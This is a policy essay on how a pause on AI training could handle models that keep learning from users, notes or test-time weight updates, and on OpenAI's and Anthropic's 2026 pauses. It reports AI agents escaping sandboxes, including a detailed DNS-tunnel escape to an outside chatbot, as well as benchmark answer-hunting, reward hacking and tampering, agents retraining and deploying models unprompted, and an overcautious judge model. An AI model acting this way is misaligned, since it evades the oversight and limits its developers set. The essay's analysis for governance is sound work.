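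Memory could also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth round of conversations. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. The mistake resembles GPT-4o's, but it arose from one customer interaction, without any training.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Across eight models, agents that wrote a small tool and later reused it did so unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues asked agents to package public software containing hidden malicious code, the most careful model refused only 7.28 per cent of the time. Neither experiment compares the agents with an earlier, safer version, so the results are stronger evidence that agents are careless with code than that they became less safe.

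An agent that changes itself does not necessarily get worse. In a list of self-improving systems, iCompaas describes AIDE², which rewrote itself 100 times over eight days in July 2026. Its rate of reward hacking fell from 63 to 34 per cent, below the 42 per cent of a version that people had tuned by hand. The system rejected about 90 per cent of the proposed rewrites, and its designers kept some of the test data hidden from it. This is a second-hand account of a single system, but it fits with the other evidence. Absolute Zero and AFlow selected for performance on tasks, and neither process had a check to reject changes that made the model less safe.

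### Learning from what people say

An assistant that learns from its users also needs a way to choose which of their claims to learn. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tested this on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Each model read short claims, 16 at a time, and used a LoRA add-on to learn the ones it accepted. Some claims were true facts about invented people, which the model could not have known. Others were lies about those people or about real facts the model already knew.

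Several recent methods choose which claims to learn by how surprising they are. Surprise is the average of −log p over a claim's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. In this experiment a claim qualified if its surprise was above 1.0, meaning that its tokens had a probability below about 37 per cent on average. This is a sensible way to find new information, but it also selects lies about familiar facts, because the model gives them a low probability. After this training, the smallest model asserted 84 to 93 per cent of all the lies in the stream, and 99 to 100 per cent of those about facts it had known. Choosing claims at random was slightly safer, with 88.9 per cent of the lies about known facts absorbed.

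Metales and Grabenheinrich had expected their main protection to be a regression test, which checks whether an update has damaged what the model knew before. When an update failed the test, the system restored the previous version. The test slowed learning but did not filter out lies. In one setting the system reversed about 38 batches per run, yet 14.7 per cent of the claims the model learned were false, compared with 15.3 per cent without the test. The test missed lies because it contained only unrelated facts, and a lie about one fact hardly affects a model's answers about others. Reversing a batch also removed true claims along with false ones.

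A second AI model acting as a judge worked better, but it was overcautious. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 1 per cent of the lies, but it also rejected almost every true claim that had no source. Microsoft's phi4 accepted just 30 per cent of genuine changes to known facts, even with a source that its instructions described as correct. Adding a separate route for claims backed by a trusted source let more of these changes through. However, retention of old facts unrelated to the updates fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, and by about 5 points in runs where the model learned most of the changes. The route also depended on attackers being unable to forge sources. When they planted a source for 30 per cent of the lies about known facts, the system did worse than with the judge alone.

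The experiment covers only single facts and small models, so its percentages should not be read as forecasts for ChatGPT. Its explanation of why the regression test failed applies more widely, because a broad test can easily miss a narrow change. Metales and Grabenheinrich also cite earlier research in which one ordinary user planted lasting false facts in a model through prompts and up-or-down ratings. OpenAI had added ratings of this kind to GPT-4o's training.

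### Updates that no person decided to start

In some systems, software now sets the timing of updates. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes a system that monitors the user's keyboard, sleeping hours and Google calendar and trains the agent's weights when the user is away. With MetaClaw, a person has at least installed a training system. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports on tests by the security company Irregular in September 2026, in which agents told only to fix an application retrained the model inside it and deployed the new version.

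A pause that relies on managers refusing to start training would not cover either case. It would also have to limit what agents can do, for example by denying them permission to replace the weights of a model in use. The Rio Times reports that the researchers who described the self-editing model in the November 2026 preprint want a person to approve every model produced by another model.

### The case for exempting repairs

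As with Composer, a ban on all updates would also preserve known faults. Going back to an older checkpoint does not help if every saved version has the same weakness, such as a reliable way around the model's refusals. The developer could add filters around the model, but removing the fault might require retraining. A long freeze would leave users exposed to the fault and give attackers time to exploit it.

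GPT-4o is a weaker example for this argument than it first appears. OpenAI made its emergency repair by changing the model's instructions and returning to earlier weights, and a weight freeze can allow both. The company needed training only for its longer-term plan to steer later versions away from sycophancy.

Going out of date is also a real drawback of fixed weights, but it can often be avoided. Metales and Grabenheinrich give the example of a public office whose assistant has to follow changing regulations. They recommend keeping facts that change often in documents that the model looks up, where staff can trace and remove them, and changing the weights only for stable facts in constant use. An assistant with fixed weights can therefore give answers based on current rules for some time, although a false document can also lead to wrong answers.

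An exemption for repairs needs a test that does not depend on the developer's intentions. OpenAI meant its April update as an improvement, and a company could describe most training as fixing a fault. Repairs can also be incomplete. When Shao and colleagues gave one of the Absolute Zero models extra safety training, its share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the original 64 per cent. A regulator could ask the developer to identify the fault in advance, demonstrate it in the current version and show that the update reduces it without adding to the model's dangerous abilities. Because this would take time and some faults are urgent, the rule might let the developer restore an old version at once and apply for permission to retrain.

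### A test gate and a rollback for every update

These cases suggest allowing an update, however small, only if the developer tests the new version before release and keeps a working way to return to an earlier one. Shao and colleagues include both requirements in a checklist for self-evolving agents, along with a permanent log of every change and a label on the versions known to be safe. They regard such measures as necessary but insufficient. Medical device regulators have their own versions of this approach.

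GPT-4o passed its tests, so what the gate tests matters more than whether there is one. At a minimum, the tests should not reuse the signal that trained the model, and they should compare each update with a fixed earlier version as well as the previous one. If a rule allows each update to lose half a point of safety relative to the last, a model can lose ten points in 20 updates without ever failing the test. At Composer's fastest pace, 20 updates would take a little over four days.

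Detecting small losses takes many test questions. For a model that answers about 64 per cent of harmful requests safely, a developer would need roughly 18,000 requests to distinguish a one-point fall from chance, or fewer if both versions answer the same requests. A computer can run a test this large between frequent updates, but the people who noticed something odd about GPT-4o could not repeat their work every five hours. A rule that required hands-on testing would therefore also limit how often a company could update its model.

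Rollback has to allow for faults that appear late. OpenAI needed two days after the full release to confirm the problem. A model that changed every five hours would have gone through nine or ten more versions by then, all built on the faulty one. Returning to the last good version would also discard every useful change since. The developer would have to restore the old prompts and memory too, and keep conversations from the faulty period out of later training, or the same behaviour could return. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a design that makes this easier by freezing the main model and giving version numbers to the changeable software around it.

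A gate of this kind does not pause learning by itself, because a model could pass every safety test and still become more capable with each update. A regulator that wanted to keep capability from rising would have to reject every update that raised it, even those that improved the product.

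## Models that learn while in use, with and without changing weights

An update can be tested before use only if there is some time between making it and using it. Cursor had such an interval in every five-hour cycle. Some experimental models change their weights while reading a user's text and use the new weights to process the rest of it, which leaves no time to test each new version first.

### Training on the text being read

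Most language models rely on attention, which uses all the earlier tokens in a text to predict each new one. This loses very little information, but the computation per token grows with the length of the text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limited attention to a window of about 8,000 tokens. Their model retains useful information from earlier text by training on it.

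They explain the idea with a deliberately crude model that sees only one token at a time. It has to predict the third token of a text from the second, with no access to the first. Before doing so, it practises by predicting the second token from the first and takes one training step on the result. The weights now hold some information about the first token, which can help with the third. In symbols,

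loss ℓₜ(W) = −log p(token t, given token t − 1 and weights W)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

where η sets the size of each step. Pre-training uses the same kind of calculation, but here the training text is whatever the user has sent.

Training on one token at a time is slow and unstable, so the full method updates the weights about every thousand tokens and relies on the attention window for the text in between. A model reading a 128,000-token document therefore changes its weights 128 times, nearly as often as Composer's five-hour loop could in a month. As it writes an answer, it also trains on that text after every thousand tokens. The only weights that change are in MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. MLP layers process each token separately and hold much of what a model knows. Each block in that quarter also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pre-training.

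The starting weights need special preparation. During ordinary training, the researchers treat each text as if a user had sent it, let the model update itself as it reads, and then adjust the starting weights so that these updates work better. In the crude model, updating barely helped without this preparation, but with it the model performed almost as well as one with full attention. A pause on ordinary training would therefore make it hard to build new models of this kind, but a model prepared before the pause could keep learning from everything it read.

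As texts grew longer in these experiments, the method kept pace with full attention at predicting text, while two designs that use less compute, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind. These results are not evidence that the model picks up new skills. At 128,000 tokens, the method was also 2.7 times faster than full attention. The experiments were small. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, before the extra compute for preparing the starting weights. Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2, has over 300 times as many weights.

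A limit on total training compute would restrict temporary weight changes far more than lasting ones. Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier trained the last quarter of its network on its full trillion tokens of daily traffic. The backward calculations would use up to 10²³ FLOP a day. Over a year, they would use about six times as much compute as the original training run, even if the company erased every change within the hour. The nightly updates in the earlier example used less than 4 per cent of the original run's compute, and the company kept all of them.

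Weights are also hard to define. Tandon and colleagues describe how several established designs, including linear attention, amount to training a small memory while processing text. Even ordinary attention fits this description with a suitable choice of memory. A rule against any updates to such a memory during use could therefore cover models that few people would describe as learning.

### Hope and its different speeds of learning

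*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google researchers, compares today's language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but forms no new long-term memories. The paper attributes this to the speeds at which parts of a model change. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, attention takes in new information with every token, the MLP weights never change after training, and nothing changes at a rate in between.

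Their model, Hope, fills the gap with memory modules that update at different intervals. The fast modules adapt quickly but soon forget, and the slow ones keep knowledge longer. When a fast module loses something, the model can partly recover it from a slower one. Hope also adjusts how it learns. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a follow-up paper on image models, describes five linked memories that store content, determine how it is represented, and control how fast the model learns and how much it retains.

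Behrouz and colleagues treat pre-training as the slowest level of a single nested process and recommend designing models without separate training and test phases. If models were built this way, a pause on "training" would have no separate phase to stop, so the rule would have to specify which speeds of change it allows. Suppose a model has three modules, which update every 500, 50,000 and 5 million tokens. A conversation of 20,000 tokens updates the fastest module 40 times but is too short to update the other two. Those two can learn only if the company carries information over between conversations, so it has to decide whose conversations to combine.

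Hope is a proof of concept. According to IBM, it predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than a standard transformer. It also beat Mamba 2 at finding details in long texts. Behrouz and colleagues tested continual learning by having Hope learn a new language and answer questions about new documents. IBM's Gabe Goodhart thinks the results leave forgetting unsolved, though updating at several speeds may reduce it.

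Follow-up work on images suggests the design is hard to transfer. *VisionHOPE* leaves out the multi-speed memory, which would have needed an additional learning objective, and controls the step size to keep the self-modifying part stable. A commercial service could not easily tolerate such instability. Google has the resources to try Hope at a much larger scale, but the published work does not show that its advantages would hold at that scale.

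### Changing the weights without changing the file

When a company updates a released model, it normally produces a new file, while the existing test reports and approvals refer to the old one. To avoid this, *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes the weights a model runs on while leaving every bit of the released file unchanged.

It relies on rounding. To save memory, companies often release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. The file stores a four-bit code for each weight and a scale shared by a group of weights. If the nearest levels are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, every value between 0.25 and 0.35 gets the code for 0.3. Liu and colleagues call that interval a cell. Training can move the weight from 0.30 to 0.33, and rounding it again gives the same code. The formula is

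weight in use = released value + M × tanh(s × u)

where M is the room available in the cell, u is a number that training adjusts, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell.

The researchers prove this last point, provided the scales stay fixed and the computer stores numbers precisely enough. It nearly always held in practice. In each of two long runs, only one of 1.4 billion weights left its cell. In a model with 27 billion weights, all 24 billion that the method constrained returned to their original codes.

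Published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of real facts this way. They could also combine facts from separate sentences to answer questions that the training text never answered directly. In one group of runs on a 1.7-billion-weight model, the total capacity for such learning was an estimated 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task used. Once this runs out, the operator can round the weights again to make more room, but this produces a new file.

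There is also a trade-off between retaining old tasks and learning new ones. An 8-billion-weight model learned six tasks in a row while rehearsing earlier material, and its weights were rounded again after every second task. At the end, it retained at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But its score on a task it had just learned fell from 0.761 at the start of the sequence to 0.376 at the end.

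Liu and colleagues do not claim that tests of the released model remain valid for the updated one. They are right to be careful, because in one failed run training broke the model, and forcing every weight back into its cell did not repair it. The released file would have looked normal, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with 11 to 29 for a working model in their tests.

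So far the method has only added knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same space could store changes in behaviour, or let a model keep improving itself, but they have not demonstrated either. They also leave open whether a model that learns about a programming library this way can write working programs with it.

A weight freeze should therefore apply to the weights a model runs on. Checking the released file, for instance by comparing its hash, would not be enough, because a company could leave that file unchanged and use in-cell learning, or simply load a LoRA add-on beside it. An honest company could use either method openly, because the update is a separate file that it can declare and remove.

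### How long a change lasts and who gets it

A ban on every weight change would prevent a test-time training model from reading a long document as its designers intended. A more precise rule could depend on whether a change lasts beyond the session and whether it reaches other users.

Suppose a security engineer spends an afternoon with an assistant, they find a way past a common type of firewall, and the assistant stores what it learned in its weights.

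| Who gets the change | Erased after the session | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| One user | The assistant uses the technique until evening. The next day the engineer has to explain it again. | The engineer's own version starts the next day with the technique and builds on it for months. |
| All users | Everyone working with the same running copy can use it that afternoon. A reset then removes it for all of them. | The company puts the change into the shared model, and every customer gets the technique, including attackers. |

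When the change is temporary and affects one user, the result is much like giving an ordinary model a long prompt. Testers can study it beforehand by starting from the released weights and supplying long, difficult texts. Their findings stay relevant because every session starts from those same weights. The assistant can still do harm during a session, but that harm does not depend on months of learning that no tester has seen.

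If the engineer keeps the change, there may be as many different models as there are users. Testers can check the updating process and examine a sample of the resulting models, but they cannot test every one. A "user" may also be a large group. If an AI company's whole research department counts as one user, its private model could learn from thousands of people and agents without being released to customers. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* is an internal model of this kind. A rule meant to hold back capability would have to cover such models, perhaps by limiting how many people or agents can contribute to one lasting version.

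Temporary sharing matters most for groups of agents. If hundreds of them work from one running copy, a discovery or a mistake by one can affect the rest within minutes. A reset ends the effect unless an agent has saved the lesson elsewhere.

Composer's live loop produces lasting changes for everyone. Patel's argument about copies that pool what they learn from different jobs also depends on such changes. The case for covering this combination under a training pause is the strongest of the four, even if each change is small.

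The rule would also need to define a session. An agent can work on one project for weeks, and if its session ends only when the project does, the company can postpone the reset almost indefinitely. A limit in hours or tokens would be cruder but harder to avoid.

### Notes that a weight freeze leaves alone

The engineer could also ask the assistant to write the technique in a text file. The same four possibilities exist, and a weight freeze restricts none of them because no weights change. The assistant can delete the file, keep it for the engineer, put it in a folder that a group of agents uses for one afternoon, or add it to a library that every copy consults.

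Companies are starting to use this kind of memory as a selling point. In October 2026, Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models with a feature called Active Memory, which carries "what matters to you" from one conversation to the next and retrieves it when a task needs it. This would count as a lasting change for one user. Meta did not explain in its announcement how the system stores these details or whether the model's weights stay fixed. Saved notes are the more familiar method, but small weight updates for each user could seem the same to the user. During a training pause, a regulator would have to find out which method Meta uses.

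*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes spending on training, on computation for each decision, and on the system that supplies a model with information. Continual weight updates add to training spending, while external memory requires spending on the system that supplies information. A training pause would still let a company spend more on that system and on computation for each decision.

Qiu gives four reasons why information can fail to help. The system may not have the information, may distort it when summarising, or may fail to select it at the right moment. Even if it arrives intact, the model may not use it well. Engineers could work on the first three problems throughout a pause. The fourth depends strongly on the model, so fixing it may require training.

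### How much systems gain from practice

In July 2026, the evidence suggested that letting models take notes improved their performance very little. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported on EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure game about exploring a wilderness. The part of the game that Epoch AI uses has 21 objectives, and an expert scored 20. The models could take notes and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below the expert's score.

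The models kept making the same mistakes, moving recklessly towards objectives and trying few of the possible starting decks. Giving them a strategy guide, in effect an excellent set of notes, added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with more exact instructions helped more, so the quality of the notes mattered, but these models could not write good enough notes themselves.

Newer models gain more from playing extra games. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page now compares a model's score after a run of ten games with its score after only two. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, nearly a quarter of the total. Other frontier models gained two or three. At the time of an outside audit in July, the gains had been zero or negative.

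A high score alone would not show this. GPT-6 Astra's results jumped when it exploited a single powerful card, which let it avoid much of the strategy the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI has since banned the card, although its best human player had used it too. A trick like that is also easy to pass on because it fits in one line of notes.

The auditors, Generality Labs, thought EBR-bench might understate what models could learn. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them, so the auditors suggested requiring agents to reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted. Companies that sell agents have good reason to add such a requirement, so a commercial system might gain more than EBR-bench suggests.

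Memory can have a larger effect within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in an unfamiliar game whose rules it must discover. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent when the standard test removed its reasoning after each move, and that the same model scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep that reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also found that Astra needed fewer actions than people did, which the organisation treats as a measure of how much experience a player needs. Astra's success in these closed games shows how much a frozen model can learn in one session, though not that it could build up expertise over months.

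*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly compares learning from notes with learning by changing weights. The researchers tried eight learning methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions, from 500 examples of each. After each stage, they tested it on all three subjects.

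The two methods that changed only the model's instructions learned quickly but retained little. One of them, GEPA, rewrites the instructions after studying the model's mistakes. It raised the financial score by almost 40 per cent, but the score fell nearly to its starting level after the biology stage. Keeping the weights fixed therefore does not prevent forgetting, because new instructions can displace useful old ones. SDFT, a training method that keeps each new version's answers close to those of the previous version, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their original levels.

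The comparison also included a form of test-time training that resets after each input. It did not improve steadily from stage to stage, which is what one would expect if the system discards what it learns. This gives some support to using resets as a limit. In another experiment, where an agent's earlier actions affected its later tasks, a written playbook and weight training both beat the untrained model, so the advantage of changing weights depended on the task.

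It is too early to give a general figure for how much external memory can replace training. Results from an 8-billion-weight model are weak evidence of how well Opus 5.5 or Astra can use notes, and EBR-bench results suggest that this ability has grown with newer models. Good tests are also recent. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) stated in June that no high-quality benchmark existed for learning from a sequence of experiences, and introduced one.

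The improvement on EBR-bench came with new models that had received new training. When Epoch AI gave the July models more games, their scores stayed flat. A training pause might therefore stop models from getting better at using notes, while the notes continued to accumulate. How much that matters depends on when the pause begins, because a pause in July 2026 would have frozen models that seemed to gain nothing from practice at the game, but by October some models were clearly improving with it.

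### Does a pause need to cover gains outside the model?

Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue in *Position* (2026) that rules focused on models will miss a growing share of progress. They say most current safety rules assume that training determines what a model can do. If this is true, a developer can test a model before release and add suitable protections. But a released model can also gain abilities from more computation per answer, better tools and instructions, or access to restricted data. They call these "non-model gains". External memory fits best with the tools and instructions, while they treat continual learning as a separate problem that may grow in future.

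Producing these gains costs little compared with pre-training, so many more people can do it. Big Sleep, which combines a language model with tools for examining code, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Google developed it, but outside groups have built similar systems. Once somebody publishes a tool setup that works, others can copy it. A developer cannot try every setup before release, so its tests may understate what the model can do a year later. Goemans and colleagues therefore want rules for whole systems, companies, agents and cloud services, along with monitoring after release.

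By this argument, a training pause that stops weight changes would stop only one source of progress. The objection is that this source may be by far the most important. If a model cannot understand a problem, notes about earlier failures may not help it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the view that the base model remains the main constraint, and want to add to rules on models rather than replace them. The July evidence supported the objection quite strongly, since even expert advice did not make the models expert players. The October results weaken it, but five extra objectives in a board game are still much less than a new generation of models might add across many fields.

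Another reply is that notes are easier to control than weights. A person can read a text file, search it for dangerous instructions and delete a single line, but nobody can read a technique for breaching firewalls directly from billions of weights. Deleting a note removes it from future prompts immediately, while removing one lesson from trained weights usually means restoring an older version or training again.

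Inspectors can read memory stored as text, but this advantage is limited. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' study became far more likely to write malicious code after reading notes about ordinary software repairs, which an inspector looking for harmful text might have approved. If millions of agents each write a few pages a day, there could be too much for people to read. Systems can also compress documents or sensor data into lists of numbers that people can't read. Rules could require companies to store lasting memory as text, though this would rule out some more efficient methods.

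A pause intended to slow the growth of capability can reasonably start by restricting changes to weights, because current evidence suggests that training adds more capability than accumulated memory does. That may change, so the pause could include regular tests that compare the complete product, with the memory it has built up, to the same model with an empty memory. If the gap became large, regulators would have a reason to restrict memory as well.

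### Limiting what a system keeps and shares

A single limit could cover both weights and notes if it were based on how long changes last and how widely they are shared. It might allow any change within a session of fixed length, as well as private memory that the user can inspect and delete. Lessons from one user's work would need approval before they reached other users, whether the company stored them in weights or in a shared library. Most people could keep an assistant that remembers their preferences, but the company could not combine millions of users' experience into a more capable product without approval.

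A rule that relies on resets would have to cover session records as well as weights, as with Composer's stored sessions. A company that saves the starting weights and the full text of a session can repeat the same updates later and largely recreate the version it erased.

Some shared corrections, like some repairs to weights, are too urgent to wait for approval. If one customer discovers that an assistant gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the company should be able to correct the other copies immediately. An exception for short, readable corrections would allow this, but it would need to limit their total size. Otherwise, a company could add a whole manual of new techniques one correction at a time.

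Such a rule would work best on services that a company runs itself. Anyone can save notes from a session on their own computer and paste them into the next one, or publish them for others. People can also keep changed weights if the model is open-weight. Sharing by hand is slower than an automatic update for all customers, but a short and valuable trick could still spread quickly.

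## What OpenAI stopped in its 2026 training pauses

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after models in testing or training reached computers that were supposed to be off limits. The pauses were voluntary, so each company set its own terms, including what the pause covered.

### The record from July to October

OpenAI explained its first pauses in the post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). The table combines these explanations with OpenAI's later statements. Inference means running a model to get output, which normally doesn't change the weights.

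| When | What OpenAI stopped | How the stop ended |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Frontier-model inference in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | OpenAI reviewed each workload and let some resume under new controls |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work could resume once its environment met them |
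| Two weeks, over by 18 August | RL on the "latest models intended for deployment" | Smaller-scale work went on under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements |
| Late September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | OpenAI resumed without live internet access |

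OpenAI's two-week pause covered only "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's, according to the company's September post. OpenAI did not say when the two weeks began and did not answer when Reuters asked, according to The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*.

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued to train and test at a smaller scale. It wanted to see how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going further. A ban on all training would have prevented some of this work and might have left OpenAI knowing less about whether the large run was safe. The weakness of exempting smaller runs is that OpenAI alone decided what counted as small. On 1 September, after the large run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, so size was not its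 only criterion.

### The escape on 20 September

The September pause began with an exercise in which OpenAI was training an agent to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) gives the details from OpenAI's incident report. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark called BrowseComp, found the benchmark's data in the stored web pages and searched it for the answer. When that also failed, the agent began testing its network connection.

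The agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a web address. The training environment's DNS server could still contact the public internet, and an outside service would forward questions sent as look-ups to the chatbot. The agent's first attempts timed out or returned an error. After it raised its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds, it received the reply "The capital of France is Paris." It then sent 18 more questions, four of them about how to get wider access to the web.

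OpenAI stopped this training run and later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences. It also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped.

The escape happened on 20 September. Both the incident report and OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), give that date. A syndicated story carried by NDTV gives 2 September, which is probably missing a digit.

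OpenAI also says in the October statement that it resumed frontier RL training and inference on 1 October. NDTV specifies that the inference was internal. The wider pause therefore lasted at most 11 days, and training had been running again for three weeks when OpenAI gave the date.

Models in training now practise on what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of saved web pages. OpenAI had previously left a few outside connections open for services such as logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, AI agents that OpenAI assigned to attack its own defences found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and tightened the network. It plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off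 internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI did not say what those improvements would be.

### Why the pause included inference with tools

When an agent trains by RL, its attempt at a task is inference, including the code it runs and the tools it uses. Everything the agent did to get around the network controls happened during such an attempt, before any weight update. OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised the behaviour correctly, but the penalty comes after the agent has sent its questions, so it can only make such behaviour rarer in later attempts.

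In an evaluation, a model attempts the same kind of task as in training, but its weights are not updated afterwards. OpenAI wrote in its August account of the Hugging Face attack that it runs a model's actions in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, during both training and evaluation. The July attack happened during an evaluation. If OpenAI had stopped only weight updates in September, equally capable models could have kept running code behind network controls that had just failed.

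Tools mattered because a model that only writes text cannot send a DNS request. The broad definition makes sense because few people listing an agent's tools would have included DNS look-ups.

OpenAI was trying to contain what its models might do, and it could restart once it believed the gap was closed. A pause meant to keep models from becoming more capable would need a different condition for ending. There would also be less reason to stop evaluations, which can reveal danger without changing a model's weights.

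### Updates to models already on sale

OpenAI does not mention updates to released models based on user feedback in its August or September post, its October statement, or the sentence that set out the September pause.

The wording is ambiguous. "Latest models intended for deployment" most naturally means models that customers do not have yet, but it could also include a new checkpoint of a released model. "All other training" in September is broad enough to cover learning from users, but only if the model is one of OpenAI's "most capable", and OpenAI did not list which models those are. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued in August, which could mean new weights or only changes to the app.

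Release dates would not settle the question either. GPT-4o's major updates came roughly ten weeks apart, so a two-week pause could easily fall between two of them. A halt would have been much easier to notice on Cursor's five-hour schedule, which allows up to 67 cycles in two weeks. What OpenAI did about such updates during its pauses is therefore unknown.

### Anthropic's pause of risky environments

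Anthropic divided its training differently. An RL environment is a practice setting for a model, with tasks, tools and a scoring method. Anthropic paused "higher-risk" environments for several weeks and let other RL continue, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). It also paused its own cybersecurity evaluations briefly and those run by outside partners for longer.

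During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier for these environments that detects when a model probes them or tries to escape. It had already made one for evaluations that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The training version needed changes because RL could otherwise have taught the model to avoid detection. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed an improved classifier.

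Some evidence supports pausing training by environment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat to get a high score. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. It behaved worse than the same model had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. However, Anthropic chose environments with known faults, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. The experiment also concerns what a model learns from cheating, whereas the August pause was mainly about containing what models do.

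The company had used two other kinds of stop earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, and resumed from an older checkpoint. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and reused those only after repairing them. The April freeze applied to the material that models train on, which suggests that the developer of a system like Composer could keep updating the weights but freeze the reward function for a month while it looked for loopholes.

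Anthropic's August pause applied to "pre-release models". That would not cover a released model that keeps learning, unless each new checkpoint counts as pre-release until customers receive it. Anthropic does not say whether it counts such checkpoints as pre-release, or whether it updates any released model this way.

*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that neither company paused fully. Each stopped only the parts of its process that it could not trust, and kept them stopped until it had precautions in place. This is a reasonable way to handle a security fault, but it depends on the company knowing which parts are faulty. OpenAI had already restarted its largest RL run, under new requirements, when the September escape exposed another gap.

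### Applying these limits to a model that learns from users

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped particular models, activities or training environments, and often combined these limits. Each kind of limit would affect a system like Composer differently.

In August, OpenAI restricted a specific model, Astra, because it might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that it had also taken an internal prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack out of use and encrypted it. If a model learns from users, pausing that model could stop every update at once, including updates made by methods nobody had thought to list. The company would still have to decide whether the pause covered every version under the product's name or only one checkpoint. If it covered only one checkpoint, the next update could fall outside the pause.

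Under a limit based on capability, small updates could also add up until a model crossed the threshold, without any single update looking important enough to trigger a new assessment. The company would therefore need to repeat the assessment on a schedule. Models below the threshold could keep learning, so Cursor might have to stop training Composer while Tab continued to train on its users' key presses. "Most capable" is a particularly loose threshold because it depends on what else the company has built. OpenAI's monitoring rules used a fixed point of comparison, requiring checks on all RL and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher".

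A pause on only one activity, RL, like OpenAI's in August, would halt Composer's live loop if it covered that model. Cursor could still train Composer to imitate its most successful sessions, because that is fine-tuning, not RL. A pause on all training would prevent this too, but a company could argue that test-time training, which changes a model's weights during inference, is not training.

The September restriction on tool-using inference would have a much larger effect if it applied to customers. Composer depends on tools, so it would stop working and the loop would lose its source of data. A chatbot without tools could still talk to people and collect their ratings for later use.

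A company could pause training **by environment**, stopping only the environments it lists as risky. Anthropic can test a simulated environment, repair it and approve it for use. Composer's live loop takes place on its users' own computers, and nobody can approve in advance what thousands of programmers will ask for. If the company lists all live use as one risky environment, the loop stops. If it lists only simulated environments, the loop continues while safer training in simulation may have to wait. A company could also divide live use, for example by excluding sessions in which the agent had internet access.

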